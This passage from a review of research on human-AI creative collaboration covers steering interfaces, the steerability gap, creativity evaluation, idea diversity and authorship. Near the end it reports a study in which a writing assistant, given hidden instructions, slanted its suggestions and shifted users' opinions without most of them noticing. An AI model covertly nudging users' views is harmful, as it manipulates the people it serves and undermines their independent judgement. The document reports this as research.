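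In the main study, 21 novices each composed two pieces to suit a picture from a card game, one with Cococo and one with a plainer editor, spending 15 minutes on each. Both editors could regenerate a selected region, so the study tested the effect of adding the four steering tools to that control. On seven-point scales, participants rated their control at 5.9 with Cococo and 3.5 with the plainer editor, and their sense of owning the music at 5.2 and 3.8. They also felt better able to express their goals with Cococo, but did not find the work significantly easier or the music significantly more distinctive.

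Many participants built their pieces one voice at a time. This helped some of them trace a bad sound to the voice that caused it, because they had already heard each voice alone. This is slight evidence that taking part in the work helps people find faults. The study did not show that the music was better, since only the composers rated it. Louie and colleagues also couldn't separate the effect of these sliders from the effect of having more controls.

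### From DirectGPT to sliders that the model suggests

DirectGPT applied direct manipulation to text, code and simple drawings. A user could select a word and type "synonym", or drag a shape into the prompt to show what "this" meant. Each prompt then became a button the user could apply to other objects, and an undo command reversed any change.

Masson and colleagues compared DirectGPT with a replica of ChatGPT that used the same model, GPT-3.5. Twelve people who already knew ChatGPT did editing tasks with a three-minute limit. They took 56 seconds on average with DirectGPT and 1 minute 57 seconds with the chat version, and ran out of time on 8% of tasks with DirectGPT and 35% with chat. With DirectGPT they also used about half as many prompts, and the prompts were 72% shorter. Participants judged their DirectGPT results closer to the target for text and drawings, but their ratings showed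 no clear difference for code.

Three of every four tasks involved changing particular parts of a text, program or drawing, which is what DirectGPT was designed for. GPT-3.5 also made mistakes easily. When asked to remove the nose from a smiley face, it often removed the eyes as well. A current model would make fewer such mistakes, so DirectGPT would probably save less time today. Participants using the chat version also found it hard to check that nothing else had changed in a long text, and one called it "basically impossible". If the program itself protects the rest of the text, the user has much less to check, and this advantage depends less on the model.

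AI-Instruments extends this approach to images and turns prompts into objects on the screen. It breaks a prompt into editable fragments, such as the subject and the style. A container produces four variations along a chosen dimension, such as different kinds of bird. A lens placed over several images blends them into one scene. A brush can pick up a style from one picture and apply it to part of another, so the user doesn't have to name it. Riche and colleagues had 12 people from a large organisation try these tools and an ordinary chat prompt. All 12 liked being able to select what to change and see several interpretations of a request. The study collected comments but did not measure whether anyone made better pictures or worked faster.

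With these tools, the user mostly decides what to vary. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) instead derives its sliders from variation in the model's own output. The program has a language model write 30 versions of a text and records the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the directions in which the activations differ most across the 30 versions. A second language model names each direction by comparing texts from its two ends. For an urgent message about a software crash, the sliders were Urgency, Formality and Directness. Moving a slider adds some of that direction to the activations while the model writes a new version.

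Sixteen people used the same small model to revise texts, with prompts in one condition and sliders in the other. With sliders, they spent 3.2 minutes per text, compared with 5.7 with prompts, and reported much less effort. They felt about equally successful with both. All of them said the sliders offered changes they wanted, but 15 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. Some had been close to asking, including one who wanted "more seriousness" and recognised Formality as the word for it. Another wanted a storm to feel more uncomfortable but had no words for the change until a slider called Dissonance appeared.

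Only 11 of the 16 participants preferred the sliders overall, which could easily be chance. They were also told to rely on the sliders in that condition, although the full system lets people type prompts too, and many wanted to use both.

### What a model can produce and what a person can get

People usually judge a generator by its best outputs. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separated the quality of those outputs from a user's ability to obtain them. Let *r* be how well an output satisfies a particular user. The shortfall between the best output imaginable and the one she actually gets has two parts:

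*r*(best imaginable) − *r*(obtained) = [*r*(best imaginable) − *r*(best producible)] + [*r*(best producible) − *r*(obtained)]

The first bracket is the producibility gap, which depends on what the model can make. The second is the steerability gap, which depends on how close the user can get to the best output the model can make. In the following made-up example, the designer wants a picture of the bakery and tries two generators.

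| | Older generator | Newer generator |
|---|---|---|
| Best picture imaginable | 10 | 10 |
| Best picture it can produce | 7 | 9.5 |
| Picture she gets | 5 | 5.5 |
| Producibility gap | 3 | 0.5 |
| Steerability gap | 2 | 4 |

The newer generator is much stronger, but she gains only half a point. This could happen if the generator can draw hundreds of kinds of shop window and her prompt doesn't say which she means. Fewer possibilities can make steering easier. When Vafa and colleagues restricted one model to a few random seeds, the numbers that set its random starting point, people could steer it better but it could produce less. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since DALL-E 3 was more advanced than DALL-E 2 and no harder to steer.

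To measure the steerability gap alone, the researchers used goal images that each model had generated itself, so the producibility gap was zero by design. They showed each image to a person, who had five tries at prompting the same model to reproduce it. The study covered 10 image models, 554 goal images and 277 people, and other people rated the results.

Raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In a smaller test with five language models, people tried to reproduce a rewritten headline without using its new words. Their last attempt was better than their first about half the time, so they made no reliable progress.

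Raters also judged whether each prompt better described the goal image or the image it had produced. They chose the goal image 54% of the time for first prompts and 62% for fifth prompts. Prompts too vague to distinguish the two images would score about 50%, so the 54% may mostly reflect vague descriptions. The rise to 62% suggests that the models missed some of the details people added. Models that follow instructions better would miss fewer details, but vague prompts would remain a problem, so newer models have probably narrowed the gap between the goal image and the generated one without closing it.

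Much of the progress people made came from having several tries. The researchers gave a language model only a person's first prompt and had it write variations, without showing it the goal or any of the images. When the model had as many tries as the person, its best attempt achieved 52% of the person's improvement. With 20 tries, it achieved 87%. Someone still had to pick out the best attempt, which the researchers did by comparing each image with the goal. This suggests dividing the work differently, with the program producing variations and the person choosing among them.

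Vafa and colleagues built such a control and tested it with 500 people. After one prompt, the user saw two variations of the picture, picked one or kept the original, then repeated the process. In one version, the program also learned how different to make the variations by training with a simulated user that always chose the image closest to the goal. On everyday images, the final picture was closer to the goal than the first in 55% of cases with prompts, 62% with ordinary variations and 74% with learned variations. The average improvement was about twice as large with learned variations as with prompts. On abstract tile patterns, which are harder to describe, the improvement was about two and a half times as large as with prompts.

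This experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old and fairly small model, because the researchers needed access to its inner workings. They also measured success with the same computed similarity score that was used to train the program, which may overstate how well the learned version performed. Still, the participants were real people, and they did better by picking pictures than by rewriting prompts.

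These results also matter for delegation, because people usually start with a prompt when they delegate a picture to an agent. The agent can do the trial and error for them, as Maestro does from a single prompt, but it can't recognise a preference that the prompt doesn't express.

### Where controls fail

Settings interact, so changing one quality can also change others. When participants in the DimSteer study rated whether each slider changed only what its label described, the median was 4.5 out of 7. Image sliders have a similar problem. Many move a model's activations in a straight line, which works well for qualities such as a person's age. For other qualities, according to *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a straight line reaches the target only by making the image unnatural. Following a curve kept images more natural and changed less of the rest of the image. People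 also use sliders for things they weren't meant to control. Some of the novice composers moved Cococo's "surprising" slider to get shorter notes, which worked only some of the time. When the results were bad, some composers blamed the notes they had written themselves.

More options don't always help, because someone has to compare them. A designer can compare four pictures at a glance, but a composer has to listen to four melodies one after another. The tools in AI-Instruments can generate more tools, which could fill the screen, so Riche and colleagues added palettes for organising them. Some participants also lost earlier edits when they made new ones, whereas a chat keeps a record of every attempt.

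The reproduction task gives people a fixed goal, but many people form their goals as they work. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) observed that professional designers discovered preferences when they saw an agent's unfinished work, and often edited it to show what they wanted. *Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025) argues that tools for refining image prompts generally help only people who already have a concrete direction, and proposes a separate stage for exploring ideas before making any image.

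Variations and suggested sliders are useful, but they can narrow what a writer considers. Someone who sees sliders for warmth and formality may never think about rhythm. In an earlier test that Mallavarapu and Gu cite, people listed the style changes they wanted without seeing any suggestions. The two main directions found by the method used to suggest sliders covered only about 44% of those changes. DimSteer therefore lets users type the name of a missing quality and get a slider for it.

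Describing a change is sometimes easier than making it with controls. Typing "Make all the red circles blue" takes less work than selecting thirty circles, and a slider can't translate the bakery's page into Spanish. Everyone in the DirectGPT study typed ordinary prompts for tasks that affected a whole text, program or drawing. DirectGPT showed no clear gain in accuracy for code, partly because parts of code are easy to name, as in "the first inner loop". One person who tried AI-Instruments found prompting faster for getting exactly what they wanted, and another preferred to write a new prompt for major changes. A third noted that people can prompt entirely by voice, but can't use a tool that way if it depends on dragging things around a screen.

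## Who leads when people and models write or invent together

Sliders, masks and variations let a person steer a generator, but they don't determine whether the person or the model supplies the ideas. In a human-led design, the person produces the content and the model prompts or advises, for example by asking a writer questions. In a model-led design, the model produces the content, such as a finished paragraph, and the person reviews or edits it. Recent experiments have compared the two designs on the quality and variety of the work and on whether people feel it is theirs.

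### How researchers judge creativity-support tools

Researchers usually study such programs as creativity-support tools, software intended to help a person create rather than to create in the person's place. A model that writes the whole paragraph fits that definition poorly. The label also depends on the task. Cherry and Latulipe (2014) point out in *Quantifying the Creativity Support of Digital Tools through the Creativity Support Index* that Microsoft Word is a productivity tool for a clerk merging form letters and a creativity-support tool for someone writing a short story. A researcher can evaluate the clerk's work by timing it, but can learn little about the story that way. Cherry and Latulipe therefore devised the Creativity Support Index, a questionnaire on which people rate how well a tool supported their creative work.

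The index has six factors: exploration, expressiveness, immersion, enjoyment, collaboration, and whether the results were worth the effort. The user rates two statements about each factor from 0 to 10, so a factor can earn up to 20 points. She then sees every possible pair of factors, 15 pairs in all, and picks the one that matters more for the task she has just done. The number of times she picks a factor, from 0 to 5, becomes its weight:

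index = (sum of each factor's points × its weight) / 3

The weights always add up to 15, so full marks on everything give 20 × 15 / 3 = 100.

Cherry and Latulipe tried this on 16 novices who each wrote a story with a partner in Google Docs. Collaboration and enjoyment both averaged about 18 points, but participants picked collaboration 3.6 times on average and enjoyment only 1.2 times. As a result, collaboration contributed about 22.5 points to the final score of 87.7, and enjoyment contributed 7. Experts, or people doing another task, might give Google Docs a very different score.

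Users rate all 12 statements from their own opinion, and nobody else has to look at the work. The two statements closest to measuring quality are "I was satisfied with what I got out of the system or tool" and one saying that the product was worth the effort. If the bakery's designer accepts a page that a model wrote in ten seconds, she can strongly agree with both, because she made almost no effort. The collaboration statements are about working with other people, so the index also doesn't measure whether she or the model thought of the page. Cherry and Latulipe intended researchers to combine the index with other measures.

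Many evaluations include no independent judgement of the work. *Beyond Productivity* (Cox, Djernæs and van Berkel, 2025) reviewed 173 evaluations of creativity-support tools published between 2015 and 2024. About 90% measured the user's experience, and 50 of the 173 used all or part of the index. Only 54% measured the quality of the work at all, and only 48 evaluations had someone other than its maker rate it. Ten measured how much people's ideas differed from one another. Two used a newer version of the index that also measures the user's sense of controlling an AI partner and communicating with it. *Artistic Practice Opportunities in CST Evaluations* (2026) adds that standard questionnaires may miss how people's creative practice develops over months, since most studies last a single session.

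### Five ways to work on an idea

Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, measured several things that the index leaves out. They asked 486 people in the UK to invent a new use for car parts such as cameras, sensors or lights, and randomly assigned them to five conditions. One group worked alone. Another had an ordinary chatbot and could use it however they liked, including by copying its answers. People in the other three groups wrote down their own idea and then worked on it with a model given special instructions.

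In the model-led rewriting condition, participants wrote an idea of at most ten words. The model turned it into a more original, useful and detailed idea of up to 40 words, which participants could edit before submitting.

In the suggestion condition, the model offered three versions of the participant's idea that were more surprising, and later suggested three ways to make it more practical. Participants did the rewriting themselves.

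In the question condition, the model prompted the participant with questions instead of writing the idea. It gave a short fact about a car feature, then an analogy from another field, each followed by a question about how this might inspire a new version. The participant chose between the original idea and the alternatives, then answered questions about the chosen idea, such as who would use it and what problem it solved. One participant began with the idea of using car cameras for video calls. After the model supplied the fact that the cameras could work in low light and infrared, the participant developed the idea into a security system that detects threats.

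Four people from the innovation department of a large carmaker rated each idea for originality and usefulness, without comparing it with the others. To measure diversity, the researchers used a program that converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then calculated how far each idea's list was from the average of the others in its condition. Participants rated their mental effort and their ownership of the idea, with statements such as "I have made substantial contributions to the content of the resulting idea".

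| Condition | Quality (1–7) | Diversity | Ownership (1–7) | Mental effort (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| Rewriting | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |

Maier and colleagues report the differences as effect sizes (*d*), the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Compared with no AI, rewriting raised quality by 0.55 and questions raised it by 0.36. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rewritten idea would beat a randomly chosen unaided one about 65% of the time, and an idea developed through questions would beat one about 60% of the time. The difference in quality between rewriting and questions is small enough to be due to chance. No condition produced highly rated ideas, since a 3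 on the experts' scale meant "low".

Ideas from the question condition were more diverse than rewritten ones (*d* = 0.76), and participants felt more ownership of them (*d* = 0.57). The question condition also took more mental effort than rewriting (*d* = 0.86), but this was because rewriting made the task much easier. As the table shows, people answering questions reported about as much effort as people working alone.

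All four AI conditions used the same model, GPT-4.1. Without special instructions, it barely improved the quality of people's ideas (0.02), so access to a capable model was not enough. Suggestions did not reliably improve quality either (0.13), although they took nearly as much effort as questions. Both suggestions and questions were human-led, so human-led designs can differ in how well they work.

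The researchers coded a random sample of 20 conversations from each condition for how much participants had added, which helps explain the difference. With rewriting, 90% simply accepted the model's version. With suggestions, 25% added nothing, and another 55% added only details the model had already supplied. With questions, everyone in the sample added something substantial of their own. Maier and colleagues think a suggestion is a complete example that leaves little to work out, whereas a question leaves room for the person's own answer. They also note that people may need expertise to judge a suggestion and fit it into their idea, so a car engineer might get more from suggestions than these participants did.

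The comparison with rewriting is not entirely fair. Only the rewriting condition limited the first idea to ten words, which may have made people feel that the result was less theirs. The diversity measure reflects wording as well as ideas. One model wrote nearly all of the final texts in the rewriting condition, and kept them short, so some of the measured similarity may be stylistic.

### What changed in the second experiment

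Maier and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 640 people and a more realistic task, which was to invent a physical product costing less than £40 for university students. This time, every first idea had a limit of 15 words. Students rated the results. The researchers also added an iterative model-led condition. The model wrote three alternatives to the participant's idea, the participant picked and refined one, and the model wrote two further versions to choose from.

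The results for quality held up well. Compared with no AI, questions raised quality by 0.49, single-step rewriting by 0.50, and the iterative version by 0.39, so the small advantage of single-step rewriting over questions disappeared. Suggestions (0.04) and the ordinary chatbot (−0.08) again made no clear difference.

The results for diversity were more mixed. Questions still produced more varied ideas than single-step rewriting (0.39), but not significantly more than the iterative version (0.14). So a model can write most of the text without narrowing the ideas as much, perhaps because different people pick different alternatives. That would fit the image experiments in which people did well by choosing among variations. Suggestions had no significant advantage over rewriting in the car task, but this time they produced much more varied ideas than single-step rewriting (1.04).

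Ideas from the question condition were also less diverse than those from the ordinary chatbot, by 0.48. This weakens the case for using questions to keep ideas varied, although the chatbot's more varied ideas were no better in quality. Chatbot users' ideas had also been unexpectedly varied in the first experiment, and Maier and colleagues suggested that some users had strayed from the task. A set of irrelevant ideas would score high on diversity, so the measure means little without a check on quality.

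Again, people who answered questions felt more ownership than people in either model-led condition. In the main analysis, the gap was 0.49 for single-step rewriting and 1.33 for the iterative version, but a supplementary table reverses the two figures. If the main analysis is right, people felt more ownership of their own short idea after a model had rewritten it than of an idea they had picked from the model's list. Participants in the single-step condition also credited more of the creative thinking to themselves than to the AI. They averaged 40 on a scale from 0 (the person did most of it) to 100 (the AI did), about the same as people who had received suggestions and written the result themselves.

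The students also rated how likely they would be to buy each product, on a scale from 1 to 7. Products from the question condition averaged 2.51 and those from the iterative condition 2.50. Products from single-step rewriting averaged 2.24, slightly below the 2.34 for people who had no AI, even though the students had rated the rewritten ideas as clearly better. These gaps are small, and the researchers treated the analysis as exploratory. Still, a model may be better at making an idea sound original and useful than at making it something people would buy.

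Neither experiment had the model invent an idea by itself, so the results cannot show that the person improved on what the model would have done alone. The participants were members of the public with no special expertise, working on one short text. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and a stronger model would probably produce better rewrites and ask better questions, but these results don't show which would improve more.

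### Why better work can make a narrower pool

Concern about diversity grew after a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which 293 people wrote short stories with or without ideas from GPT-4. The AI's ideas led readers to rate individual stories as more creative, but also made the stories more similar to one another. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel pooled this experiment with 27 others in their 2025 meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity*. On a scale similar to Cohen's *d*, people working with AI scored 0.27 higher on creativity than people working alone, but 0.86 lower on the diversity of their ideas.

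The diversity figure comes from only six comparisons in four studies, and two of the three researchers also ran the experiments on cars and student products. Still, the figure stayed clearly negative whichever comparison they left out. The gain in creativity was no longer clearly different from zero when they removed certain studies. It also came mainly from laypeople, who gained 0.65, while academics and business people showed no measurable gain. The models in these studies were mostly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the size of the gain is out of date.

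An individual gain and a collective loss can easily occur together, because people see their own work and not everyone else's. Suppose fifty bakers each write one line about their shop and ask the same model to turn it into a home page. The model follows patterns that usually make a bakery's page appealing, so thirty of them get a page about a grandmother's recipe and a sourdough starter. Each page may be better than the baker's own attempt, so each baker has good reason to be pleased, and may never learn that the shop across town has the same story. Together, though, the similar pages make it harder for customers to find a bakery with a character of its own.

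The loss also matters to a company that collects many ideas and develops only one. It cares about the best idea, which depends on how widely the ideas vary in quality as well as on the average. In the first car experiment, rewriting raised average quality from 2.68 to 3.11, but the spread of the scores (their standard deviation) fell from 0.85 to 0.74. With bell-shaped scores, the best of 100 ideas lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. That gives:

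- no AI: 2.68 + 2.5 × 0.85 ≈ 4.8
- rewriting: 3.11 + 2.5 × 0.74 ≈ 5.0

An advantage of 0.43 for the average idea shrinks to less than 0.2 for the best one. This estimate is rough, partly because the spread includes disagreement among the raters, but it shows how an organisation could improve nearly every idea it receives and still improve the best one only a little. Similar ideas also tend to share weaknesses. If 30 of the 100 proposals depend on the same sensor and it turns out to be too expensive, all 30 fail.

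In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how stories become similar as they pass from one contributor to the next. They split writing a short story into six steps: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. A different contributor did each step after seeing the output of the previous one. In some chains every contributor was a person, and in others every contributor was a separate copy of GPT-4 Turbo. Another 227 people rated the stories without knowing whether people or the model had written them.

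Readers gave the all-AI stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and the all-human stories 4.35. On a diversity scale where 0 means the stories are identical, the AI stories scored 0.19 and the human ones 0.53. Two AI chains that started from the same prompt both produced a researcher who treats a conscious AI as a replacement for his lost daughter. Of two human chains, one produced an AI that is happy to become conscious, and the other produced scientists who fear that an AI will become conscious.

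The revisions help explain the gap. Li and colleagues used another AI model to code each change that contributors made to the story's elements. About 14% of the human contributors' changes deleted an element, and 8% transformed one. The AI contributors mostly kept what was there, and 44% of their changes were paraphrases. In one human chain, the draft had strayed from the prompt and become a story about a young man asleep on a bench. The next person reinterpreted the scene as an AI's first experience of having a body, and the story's creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75. AI contributors typically polished a competent but familiar story.

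The human stories, however, became more alike in revision, falling by 0.11 on the diversity scale, partly because revisers pulled stray drafts back towards the prompt. The AI stories became slightly more varied, by 0.02, though paraphrasing alone can raise this measure. Most of the difference between human and AI stories was therefore already there in the first drafts.

### Which part to leave to the person

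If only one step can go to a person, the choice of step matters a great deal. In their second study, Li and colleagues gave people a single role in an otherwise automated chain. When a person wrote the plan and the AI did everything else, the stories were more diverse than the all-AI ones, and readers found them about as creative. The added diversity remained after the AI drafted and revised the stories. When people did the revising instead, diversity also rose, but creativity fell. Diversity rose much less when people did the drafting or reviewing.

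This result complicates the division between human-led and model-led work. The planner in these chains writes none of the final text, so the model produces nearly all the words. Yet the planner decides what the story is about and, in Zhang and colleagues' terms, has agency without much control. The human reviewer comments on a story whose main idea is already settled. Many products give people a role like the reviewer's, in which the model drafts and the person gives feedback.

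The success of human planning seems to conflict with the rewriting results, where participants also supplied the original idea but their final ideas still became more alike. The difference may be due to how much people supplied. Li and colleagues required a plan of at least 60 words and suggested that it cover things like the central conflict and the main characters. Maier and colleagues allowed ten words in the first experiment and 15 in the second, which left the model to fill in nearly everything with the most plausible details. Li and colleagues also compared human planning with no human involvement, while Maier and colleagues compared rewriting with other ways of involving a person. A ten-word idea may well add some variety to what a model would write alone, but less than a detailed plan would. A study that varied only the length of the human contribution could show whether this is so.

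The planning result may not apply widely. The contributors were strangers who spent at most 20 minutes on one step, whereas a novelist revises her work based on a plan she made herself. GPT-4 Turbo was also an old model when the study appeared, and a current one might produce more varied plans or do more than paraphrase when it revises.

For the bakery's page, the two studies suggest that the designer should spend her limited time at the beginning. She might have the program ask her what the shop is like, who comes in and what the owner hates about other bakeries' pages, then write half a page in reply before the model drafts anything. Starting from one line and correcting the draft afterwards would be easier, but would probably produce a more generic page.

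It is uncertain whether people would choose the more demanding method. In the car experiment, participants who answered questions rated the experience at least as enjoyable as the other groups did, despite the effort. But Maier and colleagues assigned each person to one method, and nobody in the question condition could press a button for a finished idea, as users of most commercial writing programs can.

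## Whether the person is still the author

In the experiments by Maier and colleagues, people felt more ownership of ideas they had developed by answering questions than of ideas a model had rewritten. Authorship can mean that feeling, but it can also mean that someone produced the content of a work, decided what it says, or has to answer for it. All four usually apply to a writer who works alone, but when she works with a model, some can easily apply without the others.

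### One letter, four answers

Suppose the council plans to ban morning deliveries on the bakery's street, and the baker writes to object. She types six points in about 60 words, and a model turns them into a 400-word letter. She reads it, corrects a figure and signs it.

| Meaning of authorship | How to measure it | Who is the author of the letter? |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling that the work is one's own | A questionnaire | Unknown until someone asks the baker |
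| Having produced the content | A comparison with the model's output | Mostly the model |
| Having decided what it says | Tracing each claim to whoever chose it | The baker |
| Being responsible for it | The rules on who must answer for it | The baker, who signed it |

In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) measured the feeling of ownership by averaging four ratings, each from 1 to 7: personal ownership of a text, responsibility for it, personal connection to it, and emotional connection to it. The baker might answer 4, 7, 3 and 2, which gives the same average as answering 4 to everything. In the first experiment, the four ratings were so closely correlated that averaging them did little harm. But the participants were writing short stories, and nobody would hold them to what the stories said.

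Measuring who produced the content means comparing texts. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) calculated what share of the three-word sequences in a model's replies reappeared in the writer's final essay. Suppose the model writes "the ban would cost us half our morning trade", and the baker changes "half" to "a tenth of". Four of the original sentence's seven three-word sequences survive, so the overlap is about 0.57. She has corrected the most important fact in the letter, yet most of the model's sentence still counts as used. Park and colleagues refined the measure by first removing whatever the model had repeated from the writer's messages. They also compared the texts' meanings, but neither method shows who made the decisions.

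This overlap also measures how much of the model's output the writer used, not how much of her text came from the model. Someone who asks for five quite different drafts and submits one unchanged could score only about 0.2, although the model wrote every word.

Whether the writer decided what a text says is harder to measure, because someone has to find out where each claim came from and whether the writer chose it or just accepted it. Even a writer who chose every claim may not have chosen the impression those claims make. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) treats this as a separate problem and examines whether a writer's use of AI changes how readers see her and her views.

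Responsibility depends on rules and promises. The council can hold the baker to her figure no matter who typed it or whether the letter feels like hers. People also seem to take credit for text that doesn't feel like theirs. Joshi and Vogel cite an experiment by Draxler and colleagues in which people did not feel that postcards an AI had written were theirs, but still did not list the AI as an author.

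### Suggestions in the writer's own style

Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, built a writing program meant to protect the feeling of ownership. They describe five interface patterns behind it:

- The program makes a suggestion only when the writer asks for one.
- Each suggestion is at most one sentence long.
- The program can imitate the writer's style, based on a sample of her earlier writing.
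- It can present the AI as a coach who helps with tone, rather than as a co-author.
- Suggestions appear in grey, and turn black only when the writer accepts them.

They tested the program on 176 people, who each wrote three texts of at least 200 words: a business email without AI, a project proposal with ordinary suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", a style and tone coach. Half of them also gave the program a writing sample. GPT-4o extracted five features of each person's style from the sample, such as formality and sentence structure, and tried to match them in its suggestions.

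On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their ownership 1.03 points lower for the assisted proposal and 0.85 points lower for the assisted cover letter than for the unaided email. They also found both assisted tasks easier, by about 0.9 points on a similar scale. Raters judged the proposals slightly worse than the emails (by 0.28 points) and found no clear difference for the cover letters. Matching the writer's style raised ownership by 0.43 points, a little under half of the loss.

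The evidence for the five patterns is uneven. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon randomly assigned only the style matching. Everyone who used the coach was writing a cover letter, so the study cannot separate the coach's effect from the task's. People may feel closer to a letter about their own career than to an email about a software partnership, so the true loss from using AI could be larger than 0.85. The other three patterns were present in both assisted tasks, so the study had nothing to compare them with. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) gives some outside support for short suggestions, citing an experiment in which suggestions of whole paragraphs reduced ownership more than single sentences did.

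The style-matching result also shows why a feeling of ownership is a poor guide to who wrote a text. About 30% of the words in the assisted texts came from the model. Style matching raised that share by five percentage points, but also made people feel the text was more their own. A designer who judged the program by its ownership scores would count this as progress, and it may be, if the sentences say what the writer would have said. But a program that imitates her well could also make her less likely to notice a sentence she doesn't mean. Without style matching, some suggestions sounded more confident than the writer's surrounding text, which at least made them easier to notice.

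Once the writer accepts a suggestion, it looks the same as her own text. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon propose a permanent record, such as a meter showing the percentage of the draft that came from AI. This would help an employer or teacher who wants to know who produced the words. For the baker's letter, the meter would show a high percentage but not who chose the six points.

### Confidence and trust during an essay

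Park and colleagues gave 302 native English speakers 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words, with GPT-4.1 available in a chat window beside the text. Before each new prompt, participants rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that they could complete the task on their own and how much they trusted the model to help, which let the researchers track how these feelings changed as participants worked.

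On average, confidence fell by about 0.12 points with each prompt and trust rose by about 0.11. Participants sent between four and five prompts on average, so the typical change was only about half a point, but changes in confidence varied widely between participants. For 57% of them, confidence ended within a point of where it began, with no big drop or rise on the way. It fell by two points or more for 27%, and another 11% had a drop of that size but recovered. The three groups started out about equally confident.

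Participants whose confidence fell asked the model to edit their text more often than those whose confidence held steady, and they tended to request a draft, then two edits in a row. Those whose confidence recovered asked for feedback on their own writing more often than those whose confidence kept falling. This resembles the difference between model-led and human-led work, except that the same chatbot allowed both and the writers chose between them.

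In this study, people's sense of authorship broadly matched how much of the model's text they used. People who lost confidence used more of the model's words and ideas than those whose confidence held steady, and they felt less like the author and less in control. People whose confidence recovered rated their authorship between the other two groups, but their use of the model's text did not differ clearly from either group's. Park and colleagues compared groups and did not test how accurately each person judged their own contribution. Changes in trust made no clear difference to people's sense of authorship or their use of the model's text.

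It is unclear why confidence fell. Park and colleagues suggest that seeing fluent text arrive in seconds may make people doubt their own ability. People who were already struggling may also have asked for more edits. Or confidence may have fallen because the essay was hard and time was running out. Ruling that out would require a group writing without AI, which the study did not have. The constant ratings may also have had an effect, since 19% of participants said the ratings distracted them or made them more careful about their choices.

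### What longer prompts restore

Joshi and Vogel tested whether people feel more ownership when they put more into the prompt. In their first experiment, 31 people produced stories of 150 to 200 words about three given nouns, such as "boy, boat, cat". Each person wrote one story alone and had GPT-3.5 write the others from prompts of different lengths.

| What the person wrote | Ownership (1–7) | Minutes spent writing |
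|---|---|---|
| Prompt of 3 words | 1.80 | 5.3 |
| Prompt of 50–100 words | 3.90 | 3.9 |
| Prompt of 150–200 words | 4.57 | 8.4 |
| The whole story | 6.29 | 9.5 |

The longest prompts closed about 60% of the gap in ownership between a three-word prompt and an unaided story, but writing one saved only about a minute, which removed most of the reason for using a model. Prompts of 50 to 100 words seem a better compromise because they closed nearly half of the gap and took less than half as long as writing the story.

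In a second experiment, 34 new people wrote even longer prompts. Ownership stayed at about 4.6 whether the prompt had to contain at least 150, 175 or 200 words, compared with 6.2 for unaided stories. So even people who wrote more words than the model did felt the story was less theirs than one they had written themselves.

Longer prompts took more effort to write, but they also usually contained more of the plot, and the resulting stories were more similar to them. The experiments therefore can't show whether people felt more ownership because they had made more of the decisions or because they had worked harder. The baker's 60 words contain every point in the letter but took her only a few minutes, so the letter should feel largely hers if ownership comes from making the decisions.

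Few people write long prompts without a reason to, so Joshi and Vogel made a submit button that people had to hold down for up to 20 or 60 seconds if their prompt was short. In a test with 156 people, average prompt length rose from 35 words with an ordinary button to about 75 with either delay. People mostly wrote either fewer than 50 words or more than 150, though, and some were content to hold the button. This experiment did not measure whether the people who wrote more also felt more ownership.

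### Whether writers keep their opinions

A writer who approves every claim in a text may still have taken some of her opinions from the assistant. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-3. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and hidden instructions made its suggestions favor one side.

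On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. Even so, those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as people writing alone to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Each assistant shifted the survey answers by about 0.2 standard deviations.

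Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. People who wrote quickly were more affected, but posts also shifted clearly among those who spent four to six minutes on roughly five sentences.

To investigate how this happens, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (*Reactive Writers*, 2026) interviewed 19 people who had just used a similar assistant, replaying each session so that the writers could explain their choices. Many writers had started by judging a suggestion before working out what they thought. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Even rejected suggestions could influence the writing, because some writers argued against them and so still wrote about the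 assistant's topic.

Records of 1,291 writing sessions fit this account. Topics the assistant suggested were more likely to appear in the final text, even after Bhat and colleagues accounted for the words that writers had accepted directly. The writers they interviewed felt in control because they could refuse or change anything, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant showed them. In Zhang, Wang and Yi's terms, they had control but had lost some agency.

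The baker is in a better position because she wrote down her six points before the model produced anything. Bhat and colleagues' account suggests that this order should help, though they did not test it. Mitchell and colleagues likewise advise people to record their own view before seeing an agent's.

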